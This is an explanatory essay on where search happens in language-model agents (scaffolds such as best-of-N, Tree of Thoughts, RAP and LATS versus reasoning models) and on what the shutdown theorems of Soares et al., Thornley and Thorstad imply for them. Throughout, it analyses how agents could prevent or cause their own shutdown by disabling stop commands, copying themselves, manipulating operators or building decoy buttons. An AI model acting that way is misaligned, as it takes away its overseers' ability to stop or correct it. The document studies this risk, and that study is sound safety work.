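# Hand-built search and search learned through reinforcement: what the shutdown theorems imply for each

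## What is a scaffold, what is a reasoning model, and where does each do its searching?

A language model can plan in two ways. Developers can write a program around the model that asks it for several options, scores them and carries out the best one. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach the model to generate and compare options in its own written reasoning. Many AI agents combine the two.

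How an agent searches may affect whether people can switch it off. Several AI safety theorems show that agents whose preferences meet certain conditions will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Neither a language model nor the program around it comes with a list of preferences, so to tell whether the theorems apply, we have to look at how each system makes its choices, starting with where it searches.

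### Models and scaffolds

A language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Ordinary software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

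An answer can be a command or a piece of code, so the model's probabilities for answers also cover every action it could propose. These probabilities first come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) until it predicts a vast collection of existing text well. A model's base distribution is the set of probabilities it gives before any reinforcement learning or selection by outside software.

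By itself, a model keeps no memory between calls and cannot run a command. A scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that calls it, stores its outputs, gives it tools and determines what happens next. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but notes that usage varies. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably, and the distinction does not matter for shutdown.

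A scaffold need not search. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a basic scaffold in which the model generates one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the run hits a usage limit. This loop does not compare alternatives. In another scaffold from the same paper, the model proposes six actions and gives each two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold executes the action with the highest average. This is explicit search, and it is a small example of a maximizing wrapper because the scaffold always takes the top-scoring candidate, although the model supplies the scores.

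### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is the text that a model generates before it answers or acts. It began as a prompting trick that left the model's weights unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that early models did badly on school arithmetic problems when they had to answer at once, and much better when the prompt contained a worked example with intermediate steps. Even adding just the phrase "Let's think step by step" helped.

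Reasoning models go further, because developers train them to use a long chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the usual method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and connects it with tasks that have a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code. The training software lets the model make many attempts at a task, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Engineers call one full attempt a rollout. If $R(\tau)$ is the score of a rollout $\tau$ and $\pi_\phi$ is the model with weights $\phi$, training pushes up the average

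$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}[R(\tau)].$$

When $R$ depends only on how the attempt ended, it is an outcome reward. For a repair to a broken program, the outcome reward might be 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Anthropic describes a common coding benchmark that grades this way, passing a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before. An outcome reward does not grade the reasoning itself, so training makes whatever text tended to come before a passing repair more likely, whether it was a careful check or a lucky digression. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this kind of training became central to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and related models from 2024 onwards partly because software can check such outcomes automatically.

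### One bug, three places to search

Suppose a function should return the median of a list of numbers. It sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, so a test fails.

The scaffold's code can carry out the search for a repair. It samples eight repairs from the model, runs the tests on each and keeps the one that passes the most tests. This method, called best-of-N, is the simplest explicit search. If each repair has an independent 20% chance of being right, and the tests identify a right one, the scaffold finds a working program with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. The gain comes entirely from selection, because the model's own probabilities don't change. More elaborate scaffolds search over partial solutions. In Tree of Thoughts, which Plaat and colleagues describe, an outside control algorithm calls the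 model with one prompt to generate possible next steps and another to evaluate them. When a path fails, the algorithm backtracks and tries an alternative.

The search can also happen in the chain of thought. Here the scaffold calls a reasoning model once. The model might first consider whether the sorting is wrong, check this against the failing list and reject it. It might then consider returning the lower of the two middle elements, work out that this gives 2, and reject that too, before settling on the average of the two middle elements and writing the repair. The chain of thought contains candidates, checks and rejections, but no code ranks the candidates or takes a maximum. If the model has tools, it can also request a test run partway through, and the scaffold just executes the request.

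Finally, the model may compare some options within the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. This search would not be visible in the text. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much search it can do. Gai and colleagues make this limit precise for a standard search problem, deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. A simple scaffold can solve it by running breadth-first search and using the model only to look up single connections. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a fixed-depth network of reasonable size cannot solve it on all inputs, even with a chain of thought whose length grows as the logarithm of the problem's size. The proof does not cover longer chains, and in the same paper's experiments on modular arithmetic, a model with a long enough chain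 of thought matched a model with a shorter chain and a search program around it. So if training does produce a model that searches, extended search is most likely to happen in the chain of thought.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022, before these reasoning models existed, the researcher Beren Millidge proposed a distinction that much of the discussion still uses. Direct optimization works out the best response to a situation when it arises. The classic example is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortized optimization does most of the computation beforehand. Training fits a function to many examples of problems and solutions, and a new problem then takes only one quick evaluation of that function. It is called amortized because the computation done in training is spread over many uses.

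Millidge took his formulas from statistics, where the "solution" to a data point $x$ is a set of parameters $\theta$ for a probability distribution $q$ that should lie close to a target $p$. For direct optimization he wrote

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(\theta; x) \,\|\, p(x, \theta)\,\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In words: take this one $x$ and search over $\theta$ until the distance is as small as possible. The amortized version introduces a function $f_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, which maps any $x$ straight to an estimate $\hat\theta = f_\phi(x)$:

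$$\theta^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\right].$$

Here $D$ is a dataset of problems with known solutions $\theta^*$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of each estimate. (The label on the left is a little loose, since the minimisation runs over $\phi$ and yields weights rather than a solution.) The contrast is simpler for an agent. In state $s$, a direct optimizer computes $\arg\max_a U(s,a)$, the action $a$ with the highest score under some objective $U$. An amortized optimizer draws its action from $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$, with $\phi$ already fixed, so any maximisation happened during training.

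Millidge concluded that amortized systems are probably much safer overall than direct optimizers. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, because its search may find an option that nobody foresaw. An amortized system generalises from its training data, so its behaviour in new situations should stay closer to its past behaviour. If the data give little probability to dangerous behaviour, he argued, more computing power even helps, because it makes the model fit the data better. The main remaining danger is that the model generalises wrongly. This is an argument about how function-fitting ought to behave, without experiments behind it, and it depends entirely on the data giving little probability to dangerous behaviour.

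He also acknowledged that training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer inside it if direct search were the best way to get the right answers, a caveat that now looks important. He thought the fixed length of a single pass made this hard, but he noted that a language model's output tokens feed into its later passes, so a computation can continue from one pass to the next. He added that chain-of-thought prompting already elicits a very basic form of planning.

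For this reason, reasoning models do not fit neatly on either side of his distinction. Amortized search can store the results of past searches in the weights, as when a model immediately produces the right median function because its training data contained many like it. It can also store the search procedure, as when a model faces an unfamiliar bug and generates three hypotheses and a check for each. Amortized optimization produced the second model's weights, but the model does something quite like direct optimization in the text it generates while deciding what to do.

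### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that meets three demands:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

If an operator presses the button while an agent is halfway through repairing a large program, the first demand requires the agent to stop, leaving the repair unfinished. The second rules out earlier moves such as disabling the stop command, copying itself to another server or talking the operator out of pressing the button. It also rules out the agent pressing the button itself. The third excludes the trivial solution of an agent that never does anything. Thornley argues that this demand matters in practice because, if the only agents people can reliably shut down are useless, developers may build useful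 ones that people can't shut down.

An agent can pass a test of the first demand and still violate the second. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for testing whether agents obey a shutdown request once it arrives, but warns that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant. The ban on causing shutdown is more contested. Thorstad (2026) drops it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thornley prohibits both kinds of interference because, in his setting, both challenge human control over the button.

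Thornley deliberately uses "wants" in a weak sense, requiring only that an agent act as if it had beliefs and preferences. He also models an agent whose training is already over. His framework therefore doesn't specify whether the agent's choices come from a scaffold, a model or the two together.

For best-of-N sampling from a model fresh from pre-training, it is almost literally true that the scaffold maximizes and the model only predicts. One line of the scaffold picks the highest-scoring of the N outputs, and the model supplies the kind of text that its training data made probable. If every system worked this way, anyone worried about the shutdown theorems could concentrate on the scaffold and remove the maximizing by deleting that line.

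Training on agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools over many steps, puts this picture in doubt. Hugging Face explains that the harness also runs during training, where it puts the agent through many tasks in parallel, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. A scaffold that keeps the best of eight repairs selects once and doesn't change the model, whereas reinforcement learning selects among a great many rollouts and makes the model more likely to produce the sequences of commands that ended in a passing test. Millidge's reassurance about staying close to past behaviour is also weaker here, because that behaviour now consists largely of the model's own attempts, including any odd tactic that earned reward. A model trained this way does more than predict what a person would have typed next. Deleting the wrapper's line would not undo that selection, though selection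 for reward need not produce a model that chooses actions by comparing their rewards.

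## What do the shutdown theorems prove, and what do they assume about an agent?

The earliest shutdown theorems make the strong assumption that an agent maximizes expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it weights the utilities by the probabilities of the outcomes and adds them up, then takes the action with the highest total.

### A payoff for shutting down

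*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this agent in a three-step game. The agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It chooses both actions by computing an argmax, so it is a direct optimizer in Millidge's sense. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary work. If they do, it gets a fixed payoff $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else, so it shuts down. The problem is that the agent's first action can change the chance of a press.

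Some invented numbers show how. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By diverting some effort, which lowers the value of its work to 9, the agent can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

- leaving the button alone: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c$
- preventing a press: $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c$
- causing a press: $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c$

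Preventing a press is best if $c$ is below 7.75, and causing one is best if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for any manipulation of this kind that takes some effort, a low enough payoff makes it worthwhile to prevent a press and a high enough payoff makes it worthwhile to cause one. The safe range in between shrinks as manipulation takes less effort. If the effort subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility instead of 1, the range runs from about 9.78 to 10.03, and if it subtracts nothing, only $c = 10$ is safe.

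Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, tries to keep the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. It adds a correction to the shutdown payoff so that the agent always expects the same utility with a press as without one. The agent then won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, but it also acts as if no press will ever come. It won't give up even a little utility to make the machines it builds obey the button. It can also have a reason to rig the button. In one example from the same paper, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the agent expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

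Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deceiving or manipulating the programmers. They argue that the agent would still search for a manipulation that the penalty's wording missed, and that "any code that runs the search seems dangerous", even if the search is expected to fail. In a maximizing wrapper, somebody wrote that code by hand. They leave the problem open and suggest that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, but offer no replacement.

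### The First Theorem: from preference to action

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents. He starts with preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's own beliefs. An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks each at least as high as the other, and has a preferential gap between them when it ranks neither at least as high as the other. The difference appears when one option improves slightly. An agent that is indifferent between two repairs will prefer whichever one passes an extra test, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between them may still prefer neither.

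The theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

- **Prevent:** try to stop the button from being pressed, which leaves a probability $f$ of a press.
- **Leave:** do nothing to the button, which leaves a probability $g$.
- **Cause:** try to bring about a press, which leaves a probability $h$.

Here $0 \le f < g < h \le 1$. After a press the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. The three actions change only the chance of a press, so time spent interfering doesn't take anything away from the agent's work. If $P$ is what the agent expects after a press and $U$ is what it expects without one, it faces a choice between these mixtures:

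$$\text{Prevent: } fP + (1-f)U \qquad \text{Leave: } gP + (1-g)U \qquad \text{Cause: } hP + (1-h)U$$

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers $P$ to $U$ will reliably choose Cause, provided that it meets six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
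2. **Transitivity.** If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
4. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It does not mind having tried to influence the button, as such. It may care a great deal whether a press happens.
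5. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent about leaves it indifferent to the whole lottery.
6. **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

A trajectory records the agent's past actions, so there are three versions each of $P$ and $U$, which differ only in whether the recorded action is Prevent, Leave or Cause. By the fourth condition, the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in this way, and by the fifth, it is therefore indifferent among the three versions of $P$ and among the three versions of $U$. By transitivity, if it prefers any version of $U$ to the version of $P$ with the same recorded action, it has the same preference for the other two actions.

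Now let $f$, $g$ and $h$ be 10%, 50% and 90%. Better Chances implies that an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ also prefers a 90% chance of $U$ to a 50% chance, and a 50% chance to a 10% chance. By Backward Induction, the agent sees that Prevent, Leave and Cause give 90%, 50% and 10% chances of $U$, respectively. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so this agent chooses Prevent. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers $P$ to $U$ chooses Cause.

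None of the six conditions requires the agent to rank every pair of options, as an expected-utility maximizer must. A coding agent might judge its work by the number of tests passed and the number of original lines left intact, and prefer one lottery to another only if the expected result is at least as good on both measures and better on one. It would then have no preference between a repair that passes 8 tests and leaves 85 lines intact and one that passes 3 tests and leaves 90, and slightly improving either repair need not create a preference. No single utility function describes this agent, but it can meet all six conditions.

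Suppose a shutdown now would leave its repair half finished, with 3 tests passing and 90 lines intact. Finishing would bring 8 passing tests and 95 intact lines, because the agent would also remove its temporary edits. With the same probabilities as before, its options are:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected tests passed | Expected lines intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 7.5 | 94.5 |
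| Leave | 50% | 5.5 | 92.5 |
| Cause | 90% | 3.5 | 90.5 |

Prevent is better on both measures, so the agent interferes with the button even though it is not an expected-utility maximizer. If finishing would leave only 85 lines intact, the two measures would conflict and the First Theorem would not apply. The agent's preferences would then give it no reason to choose Prevent over Leave, or Leave over Prevent.

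### The Second Theorem: how often an agent cares about the button

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between $U$ and $P$. The Second Theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack such a preference if its preferences are complete. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then it also prefers anything better than X to Y, and it prefers Y to anything worse than X. This follows because Completeness requires the agent to be indifferent between X and Y, and Transitivity then requires its preferences involving X to hold for Y too.

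Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long run. Then it must prefer the short run with 3 facts to a long run with 3, and a long run with 5 to the short run with 3. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

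The proportion of pairs in which the agent has a preference rises as it draws finer distinctions. With 100 possible results for each length, there are 10,000 pairs and at most 100 ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 99% of pairs. These figures count conceivable pairs of outcomes and do not predict how often a deployed agent would face one of them. Thornley calls the example too precise, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. The theorem still explains why a balance between running and stopping is fragile. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to stay on.

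Making an agent less discriminating would produce more ties but make the agent less useful. Utility indifference restores the tie in each new situation, and Thornley classifies it as a violation of Option Set Independence. He instead proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

### The Third Theorem: paying now to influence the button later

The Third Theorem shows that agents willing to accept a loss now for a larger benefit later will sometimes make sacrifices to influence a later shutdown. Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy or computing power, but that may not be enough to deter such agents.

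Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of utilities, one for each step, with "shutdown" at the step when the button is pressed. This requires a condition called Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. A perfectly patient agent does not care when utility arrives, so it is indifferent between $\langle 1, 0, 3, 4, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ and $\langle 0, 3, 4, 1, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. The theorem assumes much less patience. It requires only that the agent would, in some cases, give up some utility early to gain enough later and, in others, refuse a small early gain that would lose it too much utility later.

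Take an agent that prefers $\langle 4, 7\rangle$ to $\langle 5, 5\rangle$, and $\langle 5, 5\rangle$ to $\langle 6, 3\rangle$. An agent that simply adds up utilities has these preferences, since the totals are 11, 10 and 9. Now compare $\langle 5, 5\rangle$ with $\langle 5, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

- If the agent prefers $\langle 5, 5\rangle$, Transitivity implies that it prefers $\langle 4, 7\rangle$ to $\langle 5, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. It would give up one unit at the start to avoid the shutdown.
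- If it prefers $\langle 5, \text{shutdown}\rangle$, it also prefers that trajectory to $\langle 6, 3\rangle$. It would give up one unit at the start to bring the shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, it would make both sacrifices.

Whichever holds, the agent is willing to give up something. Thornley also gives an example in which it gives up much more. Utility here is the number of facts discovered, and the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it prefers $\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle 50, 0, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. If it is also indifferent between finding nothing for a step before shutting down and shutting down a step earlier, it prefers $\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle 50, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. It would then give up all 50 facts at the first step to keep running through the second.

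The theorem proves that the agent has preferences between trajectories. Thornley takes these preferences to suggest that the agent would spend resources to influence the button, which also requires that it can find a way to do so without giving up too much. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices. Developers could make agents impatient by giving less reward for later results, but impatience also makes agents less useful. An agent with no patience at all would pursue only immediate reward. An impatient agent is safe only if influencing the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent will make, which is hard to guarantee.

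### What the theorems assume about mechanism

None of these conditions involves a search program, a neural network or a reward. Thornley illustrates his "as if" reading of beliefs and preferences with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which acts as though it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and wants to checkmate its opponent. That description can be accurate whether or not anything inside MuZero resembles a human belief or desire.

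In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far. We don't need to settle that dispute to study shutdown, because an operator mainly needs to know what the agent will do. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley compares his Second Theorem to the claim that the behaviour we want implies incomplete "revealed preferences", meaning preferences inferred from choices. If an agent distinguishes well between runs of the same length but shows no preference across many pairs of different lengths, we can conclude without looking inside it that complete and transitive preferences cannot describe its choices.

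The theorems therefore apply equally to a scaffold that computes an argmax and a trained model that makes the same choices from its weights. They don't establish whether either system has the required preferences. Separate theorems address whether training gives an agent reasons to avoid interruption. However, three of Thornley's assumptions still place requirements on the mechanism that produces the choices, whatever it is.

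The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are stable. Suppose a model picks Leave over Prevent when a prompt offers only those two, but picks Prevent over Leave when the prompt also offers Cause. This may violate Option Set Independence, and we may be unable to find one ranking that explains both choices. A model whose choices change with the wording or order of its options raises the same problem. The agent's choices must be consistent with a single ranking, though the theorems don't require that ranking to exist as a list or a scoring function.

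The agent must also look at least one step ahead, which is less demanding than searching a tree of future moves. It only has to act as if it predicts the results of its actions. A model could do this without writing "if I disable the button, I can finish" in its chain of thought, because its weights might already make it likely to disable the button when doing so lets the work continue. Thornley doubts that an agent without even this much foresight could be useful.

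Finally, the agent must reliably avoid actions that it disprefers. Language models usually sample their output, so they will sometimes take actions that have a small probability. A model that chooses Prevent 97% of the time, Leave 2% and Cause 1% is not shutdown-averse under Thornley's definition, which requires the agent to choose Prevent every time. It would still interfere, by choosing Prevent or Cause, 98% of the time.

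Thornley points out that to be certain an agent will not interfere with the shutdown button, we must be certain that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. But an agent that violates a condition may still interfere, because the violation only means that the theorems no longer prove it will. An argument that language models are not really maximizers is therefore not enough to show that they are safe.

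### What changes when someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem but questions its relevance to an agent that someone has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog unconditionally prefers to eat the thing, but conditionally prefers to drop it once its owner asks. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes an AI agent's unconditional preferences, whereas the worrying case is an agent that carries on after people have told it to stop.

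He therefore adds a move to the game. Before the agent decides what to do about the button, a human may ask it to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so it can change the agent's beliefs and, through them, its choice. Suppose the agent values successful work at 10, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent prefers to stop.

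The First Theorem still applies in this example, but with the opposite result. An agent that now prefers $P$ to $U$ will choose Cause. Thornley would count this as interference, but Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown and so can count it as a success.

A request also changes the histories that the agent compares. Without a request, an agent might see nothing wrong with having tried to influence the button, but once someone has made one, choosing Prevent means defying that person. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences will not be indifferent between defying the request and complying with it, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and the proof no longer applies.

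The argument from beliefs depends on what the agent thinks a shutdown request is evidence about. Thorstad connects it with the off-switch game, a result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a human's utility and is uncertain what that utility is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this assumes the agent is already trying to serve the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), human override hinders an agent that treats its goal as settled but can help one that is uncertain. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that settled goals are the usual case. It acknowledges rival views, including Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference could make an agent's acceptance of correction stable.

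An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong question. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study people's reactions to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by switching it off. The agent would learn little that it considered relevant from a request to stop.

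In Thorstad's game, the human speaks before the agent acts on the button, so the game also does not cover an agent that hides its mistakes to prevent a request. Such an agent has not yet received the evidence that is supposed to change its mind, so it would have to value that evidence in advance and leave people free to provide it.

Thornley argues that developers cannot rely on training to make an agent averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose they give an agent less reward whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. Developers could not tell from the training results whether it had learned a general aversion to interference or only to avoid blocking that path. The agent could still mislead the operator, build a decoy button, recruit another agent or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Developers could train against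 each of these and still not know whether they had missed another way to interfere.

Even a general aversion might be too weak. It could hold throughout training and then fail in deployment, when the agent finds an opportunity to achieve far more than it could before. The Third Theorem makes both worries more serious, because a patient agent may give something up to look for a method that its training didn't cover, or may override its aversion despite the discomfort. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution.

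Thorstad replies that developers need to give an agent this special aversion only if it is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, which is a much worse fault than failing to do everything people want. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue for existential risk must therefore show that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He also thinks that trained models generalise better than the pessimists allow, and argues that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

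Thorstad's argument is strongest for the catastrophes he sets out to discuss. When an operator stops a half-finished repair to save money, the request is little evidence of disaster, so the agent may hardly change its beliefs about the value of finishing. Compliance then depends mostly on the agent's respect for what people ask. If that respect comes from training, Thornley's doubts about generality and strength also apply, although a broad habit of doing as people ask may generalise better than a specific rule about buttons.

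## Does a search program turn a language model into a maximizer?

Developers who build a planner by hand write part of its preferences in ordinary code. If the code always keeps the highest-scoring option, the score determines what the planner prefers. To check such a planner against the shutdown theorems, we need to know where its options and scores come from and how the program uses them to choose.

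### How the search programs work

Best-of-N compares only finished answers, so one early mistake can waste a whole attempt. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured these early mistakes with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When GPT-4 used a single chain of thought, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

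Tree of Thoughts can discard a bad first step before building on it. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it works like this:

1. The scaffold asks the model for possible first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. For each step, the scaffold asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the scaffold converts the answers into a score.
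3. The scaffold keeps the five best partial solutions and drops the rest.
4. It repeats the process from each survivor. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

The backtracking version follows one promising path at a time and abandons it when the score falls too low. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Chain of thought reached 49% even when a game counted as solved if any of 100 separate chains was correct.

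Monte Carlo tree search returns more often to branches that have done well so far. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used it in a system called RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning. One language model proposes the actions, predicts the state that each would lead to and helps to score them. Each round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the initial state, the program moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the action with the highest value of

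$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward of action $a$ in state $s$, $c(s,a)$ is the state it leads to, and $N$ counts visits to a state. The second term favours actions that the program has rarely tried, and $w$ sets the weight of that term.

2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several new actions and predicts the state that follows each.
3. **Simulation.** The program continues from there to an end point, picking the action with the best immediate score at each step.
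4. **Back-propagation.** The program uses the rewards along the path to update $Q$ for every action on it.

After a set number of rounds, the program takes a plan from the tree. With a LLaMA model, RAP solved an average of 64% of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, while chain-of-thought prompting solved almost none.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, which carries out its candidate actions in the real environment, whereas RAP searches over states that the model predicts. In LATS, the model scores each state after it receives the result of the action. When an attempt fails, the model also writes a note about what went wrong, and the scaffold includes that note in later prompts.

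This design requires a way to return to earlier states, which is easy when editing a draft program but may be impossible after an action with lasting effects. Suppose one candidate action is to disable a shutdown button. RAP would only predict the result, but LATS would have to disable the button to evaluate the action, and abandoning that branch might not restore the button.

Trying real actions improved the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 56.9% with ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 83.8% with LATS. Repeated sampling could not fully replace the tree search. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, the best of 250 ReAct attempts was right 42% of the time, compared with 63% for LATS using 50 rounds and five candidates per expansion. The agents received feedback from the test environment on whether their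 answers were right, which a deployed agent usually can't count on. The scores come from 2023 models, although the same programs can run around newer ones.

### A maximizer built around a predictor

The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a simpler planner. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of states, actions and rewards. The records also include the total reward still to come. A scaffold then runs this loop:

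1. List every action available in the current state $s$.
2. For each action $a$, have the model predict the total future reward $G$ if the agent takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction, add it to the record and repeat.

In symbols, the scaffold picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a].$$

The predictor gives each action a number but doesn't maximize anything, and it would give the same numbers if nobody used them to choose. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest" in step 3, the agent would use the same predictor to pursue the worst result it could find, so we can't tell what the agent prefers from the predictor alone. Thornley's theorems concern preferences that show up in choices. Here the predictor and the loop make choices only together, so the theorems apply to the combined system.

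In RAP and LATS, the model has more influence because it also proposes actions and helps score them. Replacing the model could change what the whole planner prefers, even if the scaffold stayed the same.

The post also describes a faster method, the decision transformer. The scaffold specifies a high total reward, and the model generates an action consistent with it. This works well on some tasks but can fail if the requested reward is unattainable. The system still selects actions for their associated reward, even though no code compares them.

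According to the post, the planner with the loop follows evidential decision theory, so it takes the action that is the best evidence of a good result, whether or not the action causes that result. Suppose the engineers in the training records disabled an agent's stop command only when they already knew that a job was going well. Those jobs ended in high rewards, so the predictor predicts a high reward for disabling the command and the loop chooses it, even though disabling it never helped. A long comment under the post calls this error a distribution shift, because the predictor learned from people who had information that the planner lacks. A planner with this fault could interfere with its button when it had nothing to gain.

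### Checking the planner against the theorems

Take a planner whose scaffold gives every possible result a fixed score. The model predicts how likely each result is after each action, and the scaffold picks the action with the highest expected score. This planner meets all the conditions of the First and Second Theorems:

| Condition | Why this planner meets it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two scores, one is at least as high as the other. |
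| Transitivity | If one score is at least as high as a second, and the second is at least as high as a third, the first is at least as high as the third. |
| Option Set Independence | Each option gets its score without reference to the others. |
| Backward Induction | The model's predictions for an action include what the planner would do next. |
| Better Chances | Raising the chance of X from $q$ to $p$, with Y as the alternative, changes the expected score by $(p-q)(U(X)-U(Y))$. This is positive exactly when X scores higher. |
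| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between options with equal scores does not change the expected score. |
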